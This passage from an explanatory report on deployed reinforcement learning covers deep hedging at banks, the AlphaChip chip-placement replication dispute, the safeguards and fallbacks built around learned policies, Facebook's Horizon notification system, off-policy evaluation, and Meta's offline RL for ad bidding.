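Every method lost money because Bitcoin rose sharply after the options were sold. The networks lost the most and had the worst tail losses. Kumar says they also did worse on every other measure, but two of the three networks had slightly lower trading costs than delta. The band lost less than delta, but only its saving in trading costs is statistically significant.

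Kumar suggests that the networks had too little data, with 8,922 training episodes where simulated studies often use 100,000 or more, and no built-in way to leave a position unchanged. A simpler explanation may be that the networks received the option's delta but not their own current holding, which Buehler and colleagues found necessary when trading costs money. Without that input, a network can't easily determine whether its holding is close enough to delta to skip a trade. Two networks had a memory and could in principle have inferred their holding, but they traded just as often. The result is therefore a reason for caution about standard networks trained on little data, but it is only weak evidence about deep hedging as its inventors designed it.

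Kumar's 11,546 test cases come from only 16 calendar days, and all the options on a given day share the same Bitcoin prices. A backtest is limited to past prices, so it can't generate another thousand independent months as a simulator can. Adding more options from the same days helps to compare strikes and expiry dates, but it doesn't add another crash or rally.

### Trade execution

Hedging determines how many shares to hold, and *execution* is the separate task of buying or selling them at a good price. Suppose a bank needs 3,000 shares, and sellers are offering 1,000 at 100.00, 1,000 at 100.01 and 1,000 at 100.02. If the bank buys them all at once, it pays an average of 100.01. If it buys 1,000 and waits, new sellers may appear at 100.00, or the price may rise.

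Nevmyvaka and colleagues backtested a policy for this problem in 2006. According to Rawat, the policy had a few minutes to sell a block of shares, with a handful of decision points, and had to sell whatever remained at the end.

Because the traders in historical data can't respond to a policy's orders, a backtest is better evidence for a hedging policy than for an execution policy. A small hedge barely affects the market, so the recorded prices are probably close to what the policy would have faced, whereas the effect of orders on the market is central to the execution problem. A large options dealer falls between these cases because its hedges may be big enough to move prices. Buehler and colleagues can include such effects in their simulator, but they say the real challenge is to model how trading one instrument affects the others.

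In 2020 the Canadian bank RBC launched Aiden, a service that executes clients' orders and, according to the bank, uses deep RL. The launch is evidence that the bank trusts the method with real orders, but it doesn't show how much the method saves.

### Live hedging at JP Morgan

JP Morgan first tried to automate the hedging of a derivatives portfolio in 2008, using delta and similar sensitivities. The team quickly gave up because the hedges needed constant manual adjustment for trading costs and other frictions, according to Risk.net's *Deep hedging and the end of the Black-Scholes era*. Its later system used machine learning. A Risk.net text reposted as *The machines are coming for your pricing models* describes a network that learned patterns from historical data and then refined its strategy with reinforcement learning on simulated trades.

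Risk.net reports in *JP Morgan turns to machine learning for options hedging* that the bank first used machine learning to hedge part of its business in ordinary index options. Hans Buehler, then a senior executive there, said the real advantage was speed, which allowed the bank to quote prices for larger volumes. The article also says the method could cut hedging costs by up to 80% for some derivatives, which is a best case rather than a measured average. After Buehler left, the bank extended the system to cliquets on the Euro Stoxx index, options whose payout depends on the index's returns over a series of periods, according to *JP Morgan's deep hedging reaches cliquets*.

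The system had to learn each portfolio separately. *JP Morgan quants are building deep hedging 2.0* describes work on a successor that uses the Bellman equation and can hedge any portfolio of options. Murray, Wood and colleagues (2022) published an actor-critic method of this kind in *Deep Hedging*. Their method also covers several levels of risk aversion at once, but they demonstrated it only in simulation. JPMorgan Chase (2023) also announced a study of deep hedging on quantum computers, but this was research, not a trading system.

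A bank could measure the benefit of such a system more easily than DiDi or Lyft could. If its hedges don't move prices, it can calculate each evening what a delta hedge would have earned on the same options, with the same prices and trading costs, so it doesn't need to alternate between methods. The main complication is that traders may override either method.

### Rawat's judgement and the rules for banks

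JP Morgan and RBC have both reported live use of RL. Rawat's March 2026 conclusion that finance appears in the record of deployed RL "only as a historical backtest" is therefore too strong as a description of what banks do, but it still fits the measured evidence in later work. Zernikov and Kumar used recorded prices, and Cherrat and colleagues used simulations. JP Morgan's system does not meet the stricter definition of deployment because the bank's public statements describe what the system hedges but not how well it performs against the old method.

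Rawat's explanation is that finance lacks fast feedback and can't experiment cheaply or safely with live decisions. This is convincing for execution but less so for hedging, where the nightly comparison would cost very little. Secrecy towards competitors is at least as plausible a reason.

Supervisors require banks to test their models but generally not to publish the results. Guidance from US regulators in 2011 called for staff independent of a model's developers to check its logic, monitor its use and compare its output with actual outcomes. The Bank of England's model-risk principles took effect in 2024. In September 2025, Canada's banking supervisor published a guideline that explicitly covers machine learning and takes effect in May 2027. A bank that hedges with a neural network therefore probably has far better evidence of how the network performs than any outside researcher.

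Checking the reasoning is the hardest of these requirements to meet with a neural network. Zernikov's study offers one possible solution. It also converted each year's policy into a short formula that corrects delta based on the option's strike, remaining time and volatility. The formulas kept much of the networks' advantage over plain delta. They did badly in the same difficult years as the networks, but a reviewer could see from the formula how much smaller the hedge would be in a falling market.

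## Shipped designs and disputed replication: chip layout

JP Morgan has published very little about how well its learned hedges work, but Google described AlphaChip, its RL method for laying out computer chips, in *Nature* in 2021. Google also released code for the method and used its layouts in several generations of its own chips. Outsiders could therefore test AlphaChip, and their results disagree with Google's. The dispute is about whether this design tool produces better layouts than engineers and older software do.

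### Macro placement

A large chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as memory controllers and computing cores. Each block contains up to a few hundred *macros* (large components such as memories) and millions of *standard cells* (tiny circuits that perform simple logical operations). Macro placement means choosing positions for the macros so that the cells and wires fit well around them.

The positions matter because signals take time and power to travel along wires. If two closely connected memories sit in opposite corners, signals between them may arrive too late for the chip's clock, but packing everything close together may leave no room for the wires. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues calculate that there are more than $10^{2500}$ ways to place 1,000 groups of components on a grid of 1,000 cells. Commercial design software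 can take up to 72 hours to evaluate a single layout, and human designers traditionally repeated the cycle of placement and evaluation for months.

### One macro at a time

AlphaChip places the macros on a grid that averages about 30 rows and 30 columns. It places the largest first, so that they don't run out of space. An action mask, like the one at the ETA factory, removes positions where the next macro would not fit. Once all the macros are in place, a simpler program positions the standard cells, which it has grouped into a few thousand clusters. It treats the wires as springs that pull connected clusters together, and pushes overlapping clusters apart.

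The policy trains with PPO and gets a single reward when the layout is complete:

$$R = -W - \lambda C - \gamma D$$

$W$ is an estimate of the total wirelength, $C$ measures congestion (how crowded the routes for wires are) and $D$ measures how densely the components are packed. The *Nature* paper sets both weights, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$, to 0.01. The earlier *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) set a fixed limit on density instead of including it in the reward.

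The wirelength estimate for a group of connected components is half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle that contains them:

$$(\max x - \min x) + (\max y - \min y)$$

For components at (1, 2), (4, 6) and (3, 1), the rectangle is 3 wide and 5 high, so the estimate is 8. Moving the second component down to (4, 3) reduces the estimate to 5.

Mirhoseini and colleagues say the underlying problem is a contextual bandit, since a program could in principle choose the whole layout as one action. They split it into steps because this makes the limits on space easier to enforce. But a policy that has placed 300 macros must then learn from one number which of its 300 choices were good. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for needing too many trial layouts.

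### Why the reward can favour a worse chip

Engineers ultimately care about a chip's speed, power use and area. RL needs tens of thousands of trial layouts, too many to evaluate with commercial software, so AlphaChip's reward uses estimates that take milliseconds to calculate. None of these estimates measures timing directly. Mirhoseini and colleagues expected shorter wires to improve timing and power, which is often true but not guaranteed.

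Suppose one layout has 100 wires of length 10, for a total of 1,000. Another has 99 wires of length 9 and one of length 60, for a total of 951. The second layout earns a higher reward if congestion and density are equal. But if a signal can travel at most 40 units in one clock cycle, the second layout fails and the first works.

Engineers check two timing measures after the wires are in place. The *worst violation* is how late the latest signal arrives, and the *total violation* is the sum of all the lateness across the chip. A few long paths can determine both, so small changes in macro positions can alter them a lot.

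### Pre-training on earlier chips

Most placement programs start from scratch on every block. AlphaChip is meant to improve with experience, which requires a policy that can handle blocks with different numbers of components and different connections. It uses a *graph neural network*, which describes each component $i$ with a list of numbers $v_i$ and each connection with a list $e_{ij}$. The network repeatedly updates them:

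$$e_{ij} = f(v_i, v_j, w_{ij}) \qquad\qquad v_i = \text{mean}_j\,(e_{ij})$$

Here $f$ is a small neural network and $w_{ij}$ is a weight for the connection. After one round, a component's numbers reflect its neighbours, and after two they also reflect its neighbours' neighbours. Two memories with similar roles can therefore get similar numbers even if they belong to different chips.

Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained this network to predict the rewards of 10,000 layouts of five blocks from Google's AI chips, called TPUs. They then built it into the policy and pre-trained the policy with RL on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours. The pre-trained policy can lay out a new block in less than a second, or it can *fine-tune* (train further) on that block.

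In their tests, 12 hours of fine-tuning gave a better reward than 24 hours of training from scratch. Policies pre-trained on 20 blocks also did better than those pre-trained on two or five.

### The 2021 results

The main comparison used five TPU blocks not used in pre-training. AlphaChip was fine-tuned on each for up to six hours, then commercial software placed the standard cells and measured the result. The human layouts came from the previous TPU, whose designers had worked on them for months. Each pair gives the human result first and AlphaChip's second, and lower numbers are better in every column.

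| Block | Worst violation (ps) | Total violation (ns) | Power (W) | Wirelength (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 / 84 | 47.6 / 23.3 | 3.74 / 3.59 | 51.1 / 51.3 |
| 2 | 75 / 59 | 98.1 / 170.0 | 3.56 / 3.13 | 62.9 / 59.1 |
| 3 | 18 / 11 | 0.2 / 2.2 | 1.42 / 1.38 | 20.7 / 20.8 |
| 4 | 58 / 52 | 17.9 / 0.7 | 2.17 / 2.21 | 29.2 / 28.5 |
| 5 | 107 / 68 | 97.2 / 141.0 | 3.23 / 3.28 | 38.0 / 36.6 |

Mirhoseini and colleagues call AlphaChip's layouts "superior or comparable" to human ones in all key metrics. That is fair for power and wirelength, but AlphaChip's total violation was higher on three of the five blocks. The paper also gives only one result per block for these noisy measures. The table is good evidence that AlphaChip can produce usable layouts quickly, but weaker evidence that its layouts are better than human ones.

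The paper also compared AlphaChip with two older methods. RePlAce, an academic program that treats components as electric charges that repel each other, took less than an hour, but Mirhoseini and colleagues judged its layouts for blocks 1, 2 and 3 unusable. Simulated annealing, which improves a layout through random changes, produced layouts with 14.4% higher wirelength and 24.1% higher congestion than AlphaChip's. For the annealing comparison, the researchers used only the quick estimates and did not measure timing or power.

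### AlphaChip in Google's chips

In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) list the designs that used AlphaChip's layouts: 10 blocks of the TPU v5e in 2020, 15 of the v5p in 2021, 25 of Trillium, a later TPU, in 2022, and 7 of Axion, a general-purpose processor, in 2024. They say winning the TPU team's trust took a long time.

The growing numbers are good evidence that the layouts met the requirements of very valuable chips. But Google manufactures only one layout of each block, so a shipped chip can't show how an alternative would have performed. Other engineers and software also keep working on the design after the macros are placed. For the chip in the *Nature* paper, a third party did the detailed wiring and the clock circuits.

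An unpublished test from May 2020 is more informative. Engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 TPU blocks by final quality, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial program on 13 blocks, lost on four and tied on three. Against another, it won on 15, lost on one and tied on four. It also produced the best layout more often than the human designers did. The comparison was well designed, but Goldie and colleagues say software licences prevent them from publishing the details, so nobody outside Google can check it.

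### The dispute from 2022 to 2025

*Stronger Baselines*, the first detailed critique, came from another group of Google researchers, with outside co-authors. They argued that a better version of simulated annealing outperformed RL. They also tested older public circuits from IBM, and on one of these, RL's layout needed 60% more wire than RePlAce's, partly because the coarse grid forced small macros apart.

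Google declined to publish the paper in February 2022. According to Goldie and colleagues, an internal committee decided that the experiments did not support its conclusions. They say they also gave the committee short scripts with which RL beat the paper's improved annealing.

Google fired a researcher who had alleged fraud, and he sued for wrongful termination. Goldie and colleagues cite a court declaration in which a Google investigator reported that the researcher suspected fraud but said he had no evidence of it.

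Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), at the University of California, San Diego, published the first outside test. Google had released the code that places the standard cells and the code that calculates the reward only as compiled programs, so the researchers had to reverse-engineer and rewrite both. In their tests, human designers, annealing and commercial software generally did better than RL.

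Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, drew on both critiques. He argued that the *Nature* paper's five secret blocks were too few, that its baselines were weak, and that its six-hour figure left out pre-training time. He also pointed out that the reward ignored timing, one of the measures on which the paper claimed success.

*Nature* added a note in September 2023 that it was investigating the paper. According to Goldie and colleagues, an editor wrote in April 2024 that "there is little that actually needs correcting". The journal published an addendum that September and removed the note. At the same time, Google DeepMind announced the AlphaChip name in *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* and released the weights of a pre-trained policy. The outcome supports the paper's integrity but doesn't show which method will work best for other chip designers.

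Goldie and colleagues published their full reply in November 2024. They argued that the San Diego team had run the method improperly by skipping pre-training, using too little computing power, stopping training too early and testing on outdated kinds of chips. Cheng and colleagues responded with *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025.

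Several people in the dispute have a stake in its outcome, so results that others can reproduce are especially valuable. Kahng helped develop RePlAce, supervised Markov's doctorate and reviewed the *Nature* paper. Markov has worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and Goldie and colleagues say he was a co-author of *Stronger Baselines*. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded their own chip-design company, Ricursive Intelligence.

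### The updated test

Cheng and colleagues tested three public processor designs: Ariane (133 macros), BlackParrot (220) and MemPool (324). They laid out each design in three manufacturing technologies, known as 45, 12 and 7 nanometres (nm), where smaller numbers are newer. Commercial software finished every layout, including the detailed wiring. The table shows results for the 45 nm version of BlackParrot. The proxy cost is the negative of the reward, so lower is better.

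| Method | Proxy cost | Wirelength (m) | Power (W) | Total violation (ns) | Time (h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4.57 | 1,487 | 64 |
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 4.82 | 1,203 | 57 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4.51 | 3,013 | 11 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4.49 | 868 | 0.3 |
| Commercial software | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4.43 | 356 | 0.3 |
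| Human designers | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4.47 | 322 | Under 12 |

Here, the ranking by proxy cost is almost the reverse of the ranking by timing. Annealing has the lowest proxy cost but the largest total timing violation, while the human layout has the highest proxy cost and the smallest violation.

The weights help explain this. Cheng and colleagues gave congestion and density a weight of 0.5 each, following a Google engineer's advice on density. Wirelength then makes up only about 7% of AlphaChip's proxy cost on BlackParrot, so spreading components out lowers that cost much more than shortening wires does. The human layout was more crowded, but the software could still wire it without breaking any manufacturing rules, so the extra spacing that lengthened AlphaChip's wires wasn't needed.

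BlackParrot is an extreme case, so Cheng and colleagues also measured how well the proxy cost ranked 30 good layouts of Ariane in 7 nm technology. They used Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The proxy cost had a correlation of 0.40 with wirelength, 0.32 with power and 0.09 with the total violation. Without ties, a correlation of 0.09 means the layout with the better proxy cost also has the better total violation in about 55% of pairs, which is indistinguishable from chance with only 30 layouts.

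Goldie and colleagues had said of a similar 2023 result that a weak positive correlation is normal for machine learning, and that language models also train on a noisy signal. They also objected that the 2023 test included only layouts with a low proxy cost. Leaving out bad layouts does tend to weaken a correlation, so the proxy may be more useful for rejecting poor layouts than for choosing among good ones. But designers need to choose among good layouts at the end of the process, and the proxy gives them almost no help in comparing timing.

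Across all nine combinations of design and technology, the pre-trained AlphaChip compares with the other methods as follows.

| Method | Shorter wires than AlphaChip | Smaller total violation than AlphaChip |
|---|---|---|
| Human designers | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Commercial software | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| RePlAce | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Simulated annealing | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The evidence that human designers and commercial software outperform AlphaChip is stronger than the evidence that annealing does. Cheng and colleagues conclude that annealing remains superior to AlphaChip, but AlphaChip had the smaller total violation in five of the nine cases (they count six). It also had a better proxy cost than annealing in every technology on MemPool, the largest of the three designs.

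Most of these results come from single runs. To measure the effect of chance, Cheng and colleagues repeated the 7 nm Ariane test with nine runs of AlphaChip trained from scratch and ten of annealing. Annealing's wires were 11% shorter on average, many times the variation between runs. AlphaChip's total timing violation averaged 160 ns with a standard deviation of 88 ns, so a single run is weak evidence about timing. They did not repeat runs of the pre-trained version in this way.

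### Pre-training and computing power

Goldie and colleagues said that testing AlphaChip without pre-training was like testing a version of AlphaGo that had never seen a game of Go. The updated test supports their view that pre-training helps on larger designs. Pre-training shortened the wires on the 45 nm version of BlackParrot by 31%. On the 7 nm version of MemPool, training from scratch failed completely, while the pre-trained policy produced a usable layout. On Ariane, pre-training made little difference to how long the policy took to reach a good layout.

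The comparison with other methods uses Google's own pre-trained weights, so a lack of pre-training can't explain AlphaChip's results there. A mismatch between the training blocks and the test designs might explain them, since Google pre-trained the released policy on TPU blocks and the test designs are general processors. Pre-training could help more within Google, where a new TPU block may closely resemble blocks from the previous generation.

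Cheng and colleagues also tried pre-training their own policy on altered copies of their designs, and it did worse than Google's. On MemPool, pre-training worked with three or four altered copies but failed with five or seven, whereas Google had found that more blocks improved the policy. These short experiments suggest that another company could find pre-training difficult, though larger ones might have succeeded.

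The objection about computing power is now much weaker. In 2023, the San Diego team used 26 programs to collect experience, compared with 512 in the *Nature* work, and 8 graphics processors (GPUs) instead of 16. The updated test used 256 collecting programs and the same 8 GPUs, but trained for much longer. If one GPU counts as ten ordinary processors, as in the *Nature* paper, the BlackParrot run took about 21,500 processor-hours, compared with the 1,920 that paper reports for a block.

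Cheng and colleagues also doubled the recommended number of training rounds. Google had published a reference result for only one design, the 7 nm Ariane, with a proxy cost of 0.787. Cheng and colleagues reached a better proxy cost of 0.761, which is strong evidence that they ran the software correctly. Annealing did better still, at 0.750.

More training doesn't always solve the problem of failed runs. Cheng and colleagues ran AlphaChip twice on the same machine with the same design and random seed, and one run succeeded while the other failed. A design team has to allow time for such failures as well as for training.

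### Initial placements

To prepare a chip design, AlphaChip sorted the standard cells into clusters using rough positions from commercial software. Critics suspected that these positions gave RL a hidden advantage. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues found that removing them made wires up to 10% longer on one design.

Goldie and colleagues replied that the policy never sees these positions. On a TPU block, they got almost the same wirelength and timing without them. In the critics' updated test on the 7 nm Ariane, layouts made without the commercial positions were also about as good as those made with them. Each side tested only one design, but the critics' own result supports Google, so this objection is now much weaker.

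### Undisclosed data

Google has never released the TPU blocks behind the *Nature* paper's main table, so outsiders can't reproduce it. Goldie and colleagues point out that a separate Google team reproduced the results before the code was released. They also complain that the San Diego team did not share the files needed to check its own 2023 results, despite more than ten requests.

The updated test largely addresses that complaint, with public scripts, data and new 7 nm designs. Other researchers have independently reproduced its annealing results. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published outside replication of the *Nature* paper's claims.

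They also found that the released code differs from the paper. In the paper, the strength of a connection between two components depends on how many registers (clocked storage elements) lie between them, which matters for timing. The code counts only direct connections, so a test of the public code is not quite a test of the system Google described.

The new public designs don't fully represent Google's chips either. One 7 nm technology they use is an academic model rather than a real factory's process. Google's Ariane files use a real process but lack the information needed to measure timing. AlphaChip could therefore have been the best option for Google's TPUs and still be a poor choice for most other chips.

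Google could test this by running AlphaChip, the improved annealing and current commercial software several times on the same recent TPU blocks. It could keep the designs secret by publishing each result as a ratio, as Cheng and colleagues did for their confidential 12 nm technology. Their commercial software supplier also let them publish their scripts, so licences may be less of an obstacle than in 2020.

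### Weak baselines

Simulated annealing starts with a complete layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every improvement, and it keeps a change that raises the cost by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/t}$, where the temperature $t$ falls over time. A change that raises the cost by 0.005 has a 37% chance of being kept when $t$ is 0.005, but less than a 1% chance when $t$ is 0.001. The program can therefore escape from a mediocre layout early on, and later it makes only small improvements.

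The *Nature* paper's version of simulated annealing could swap, shift or flip macros. Cheng and colleagues added two kinds of move and more sensible starting layouts, such as a spiral of macros around the edge. They also ran 80 searches at once, and nine times during the run they replaced all of them with copies of the best eight. The copying technique dates from 1994, so a strong annealing baseline was possible in 2021.

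On an enlarged Ariane with 532 macros, annealing produced wires 12% shorter than AlphaChip's after running for 10 hours on a single server, compared with 189 hours for AlphaChip. Google had cited its use of AlphaChip on blocks with more than 500 macros as evidence that the method works at that size. The test shows that annealing can handle such blocks too, which doesn't contradict Google's claim.

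The evidence about RePlAce is more mixed. Markov says the *Nature* paper misused the program by giving it clusters of cells instead of individual ones. Mirhoseini and colleagues had found that clusters improved its results, and Goldie and colleagues say they discussed the settings with Kahng before publication. In the updated test, a newer version of RePlAce produced layouts with timing about as good as AlphaChip's, in less than an hour on one processor.

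Goldie and colleagues also object to comparing AlphaChip with commercial software that was released years later and might have borrowed from it. Cheng and colleagues therefore tested the 2019 and 2020 versions of the same commercial program on the 7 nm Ariane. Both versions produced wires about 13% shorter than AlphaChip's, but with larger total violations. On this design, the program already had its wirelength advantage before the *Nature* paper.

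### Outside use and newer methods

MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company, has extended AlphaChip for its most advanced chips. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* names a Dimensity processor for Samsung phones as one of them. This is useful evidence that the method can work outside Google, but there is no published comparison, and MediaTek's version may differ considerably from the public code.

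Google's version has changed too. In *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Songhori and colleagues (2021) replaced the spring-based placement of standard cells with DREAMPlace, a newer program that Google now recommends. Cheng and colleagues left DREAMPlace out of their main comparison because they wanted to test the original claims, so their results are better evidence about the original 2021 method than about the best version available today.

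More recently, researchers have tried to fix the reward or the search. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* proposes learning the reward from expert layouts, which could capture requirements that wirelength and congestion miss, such as power delivery. *RollPlace* (October 2026) uses Monte Carlo rollouts, which evaluate a choice by simulating how the rest of the task might go.

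Cheng and colleagues note that researchers have published many RL methods since 2021 but have mostly tested them on old competition circuits, without measuring timing or power after the wiring is complete. Researchers can now measure both using the group's public designs and scripts.

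## What engineers had to build around the learner

AlphaChip chooses positions for the macros, and conventional software finishes the layout. Most other learned policies also perform a narrow task within a system that engineers built by other means. The table shows where each learner's training experience came from, what the finished policy controls, what limits it and what takes over if it fails. A dash marks anything the main published accounts don't describe.

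| Case | Source of experience | What the policy controls | What limits it | What takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETA heating network | Calibrated simulator | Heat sources and storage tank | Action mask | Existing rules |
| BCOOLER | Plant records and live data | Chiller-plant settings | Limits on actions and predicted readings | Existing rules, until a person restarts it |
| Loon balloons | Simulator with past weather and added noise | Up, down or stay | Safety layer | Another controller near no-fly zones, onboard computers after a loss of contact |
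| GT Sophy | The game itself | Steering, accelerator and brake | Penalties for contact | – |
| Swift drone | Simulator corrected with flight data | Thrust and rotation | – | – |
| DiDi matching | Live trips | Part of the matching weights | Assignment solver and business rules | – |
| Lyft matching | Live trips | Part of the matching weights | Assignment solver | – |
| Uber matching | Past trips and idle periods | Part of the matching weights | Assignment solver | Lower weight on learned values if predictions worsen |
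| Amazon inventory | Simulator made from sales records | Order quantities | – | – |
| Alibaba inventory | Recent sales records | Coefficients of a stock target | Base-stock formula | – |
| Siemens turbines | Turbine records | Fuel distribution | Normal turbine controls | – |
| Yokogawa column | Simulated or real trials | Two valves | – | Manual operation |
| JP Morgan hedging | Historical data and simulated trades | Hedge positions | – | – |
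| AlphaChip | Trial layouts scored with quick estimates | Macro positions | Action mask | Another layout |
| Facebook notifications | Old system's logs, then live data | Send or drop | Adjustable threshold | – |
| Meta ad bidding | Live logs with added noise | A couple of dozen numbers in a bidding rule | Form of the existing rule | Original numbers |
| Alibaba ad bidding | Simulator that replays auction logs | Hourly setting of a bidding model | 100 possible levels | – |

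Fallbacks are best documented for cooling and heating plants and for balloons, where a few bad decisions can damage equipment. A dash may mean only that a company hasn't described its fallback. DiDi and Alibaba also get some protection from the solver or formula that turns the learned numbers into decisions.

### Facebook's production loop

Much of the surrounding engineering is similar whatever the policy controls. Rawat considers *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) the clearest public account of it. Horizon was Facebook's software for training and running RL policies, later renamed ReAgent, the name Li uses. Its best-documented use was deciding which notifications to send to people's phones.

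The loop starts with logging. For each notification, the live system records the state, the possible actions, the action it took and the probability it had assigned to that action. The outcome may arrive hours or days later, so product teams give each record a unique key to match the decision with its outcome.

Horizon stores separate business metrics rather than a reward, and calculates the reward during training as a weighted sum. Suppose each interaction adds 1 to the reward and each notification subtracts 0.2. A notification that leads to one interaction then earns 0.8, and one that leads to nothing earns −0.2. If engineers decide people are getting too many notifications, they can subtract 0.4 instead and retrain on the same records.

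Before training, another tool checks whether the task needs RL. It learns to predict the next state and the reward, then replaces one input at a time with its average value to see how much worse the predictions get. If no input helps predict the next state, the decisions don't form a sequence and a simpler method is enough. Gauci and colleagues say the tool caught many badly defined problems but can't catch all of them.

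The trained network estimates the return $Q$ from sending a notification and from dropping it. The system sends the notification if

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(Q_{\text{send}} - Q_{\text{drop}})}} \ge \text{threshold}$$

If sending is worth 5.0 and dropping 4.2, the sigmoid of the difference is 0.69, so the system sends the notification at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.7. A PID controller adjusts the threshold to keep the share of notifications sent close to the old system's, so an improvement is unlikely to come simply from sending more. But the policy can't reduce the total volume if the old system sent too many.

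Facebook trained the first version on the old system's logs, released it to a fraction of users, and then retrained it every day on the data it generated. In a live test, it performed about as well as the old system at first and soon did better. Gauci and colleagues credit the daily retraining, because a learner trained only on another system's decisions can badly overestimate the value of actions that system rarely took. That is plausible, but the test didn't include a version without retraining, and some benefits of better notifications may take days to appear even without retraining. They call the final improvement significant but don't give a percentage.

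### Estimating results from old logs

Horizon runs six methods of *off-policy evaluation* between training and release. These use records made under an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform. The simplest way to correct for the difference between the two policies is *importance weighting*, which is why Horizon logs probabilities.

Suppose the old policy sends 80% of a certain kind of notification and the new one would send 20%. In ten records, the eight sent notifications earned 1 each and the two dropped ones earned 2 each, because those people opened the app anyway. The plain average is 1.2. Importance weighting multiplies each reward by the new policy's probability of that action divided by the old policy's:

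$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Sent:}\quad & 8 \times \tfrac{0.2}{0.8} \times 1 = 2 \\
\text{Dropped:}\quad & 2 \times \tfrac{0.8}{0.2} \times 2 = 16 \\
\text{Estimate:}\quad & (2 + 16) / 10 = 1.8
\end{aligned}$$

The new policy would indeed earn $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 2 = 1.8$ per notification. But two records supply 16 of the 18 points, so an unusual result in either would distort the estimate. A common measure of this problem is the *effective sample size*, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, where $w$ is each record's weight. Here it is 3.1, so the ten weighted records give about as much information as three equally weighted ones.

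The problem grows quickly when decisions form a sequence, because the weights multiply. The new policy would drop ten notifications in a row about 11% of the time, but the old policy does so about once in ten million sequences, so each such record would have a weight of more than a million.

Engineers often cap the weights, which makes the estimates steadier but slightly biased. YouTube uses similar weights to train its recommender and caps them at about 20. Rawat reports that watch time fell by 0.52% when YouTube raised the cap to about 148. YouTube also had to estimate the old probabilities with a second network, because some of its earlier recommenders always made the same choice or were outside the team's control.

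Another approach, the *direct method*, learns a value function from the records and uses it to score the new policy. A *doubly robust* estimate combines this with importance weighting. Gazi and colleagues explain that the combined estimate can be correct in the long run even if one of its two components is wrong.

### When the logs miss the important situations

Rawat tested these methods in a simulated shop where the true value of each policy was known. The shop serves 40 customers in turn and offers each customer one of six discounts, from zero to 25%. Customers compare their discount with the average of earlier ones, so frequent discounts reduce later sales. The six candidate policies had true values from 3.61 to 3.95, and the best policy was to charge full price.

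Rawat then tried to pick the best policy using three sets of records. The first came from random discounts, the second from a short-sighted pricing rule with some random exploration, and the third from seven past policies. Each set contained 500 sequences of 40 customers. The table shows how much value the shop would lose on average by adopting the policy with the highest estimate.

| Source of the records | Direct method | Importance weighting | Doubly robust |
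|---|---|---|---|
| Random discounts | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Short-sighted rule | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Seven past policies | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

Picking one of the six policies at random would lose about 0.20 on average. The direct method did no better than that when discounts were random, even though the records included every discount many times.

The random records included too few of the situations that the best policy would face. About 3,300 of the 20,000 random decisions were at full price, but nearly all those customers had seen an average discount of around 12.5%. A shop that usually charges full price has customers who expect almost no discount. In 75% of its visits, the best policy faced customers who expected smaller discounts than 99% of those in the random records. The records from seven past policies covered this range, because some of those policies had rarely offered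 discounts.

Importance weighting failed for a different reason. In the random records, the effective sample size for the full-price policy was 1.5 out of 500. It rose to 69 with the seven past policies, but importance weighting still led to poor choices overall.

A company that has used several pricing policies over the years may therefore have more useful records than one that has randomised around a single policy. These results come from one simulated market, with only 500 sequences in each set, so the exact losses won't apply elsewhere. But the same weakness applies to any task where a policy changes the situations it later faces, and such tasks are the main reason to use RL.

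### What exploration cost Meta

Meta's bidding engineers said they could evaluate a trained policy only with live tests, which were slow and expensive. They also needed records of bids that the existing rule would not have made. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* (Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes how the engineers collected those records.

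The right bid can differ between campaigns by several orders of magnitude, so the engineers varied each bid by a percentage of its size, with a standard deviation of 5% and a cap of 50%. In two weeks on a fraction of traffic, they recorded 1.2 billion decisions from 200,000 campaigns. Varying the bids lowered performance on that traffic by about half a percent.

To learn from these records, Meta used an actor-critic method with the existing bidding rule as the actor. Training adjusted only the numbers in that rule. The critic, a neural network, never had to run live, so it could use information that the rule doesn't receive.

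A critic trained on old records may overrate bids it has never seen. Meta therefore used *conservative* training, which adds a penalty to the critic's usual error:

$$\alpha \left[ \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \beta}\, Q(s,a) \right]$$

Here $\beta$ is the policy that produced the records. The first term is close to the highest value the critic assigns to any bid, and the second is the average value of bids like those in the records. Suppose there are three possible bids and only one appears in the records. If the critic values all three at 10, the bracketed difference is 1.1. If its value for one of the unseen bids rises to 15, the difference grows to 5.0, so training pushes that value back down.

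Meta tuned the weight $\alpha$ in an internal simulator with 100 kinds of campaign. With $\alpha$ at 1.0, the bidding rule hardly changed, and at 0.01 learning was unstable. At 0.1, the simulated gain stayed above 0.5% once training had passed 400,000 steps, so the engineers could choose a version without testing many of them live.

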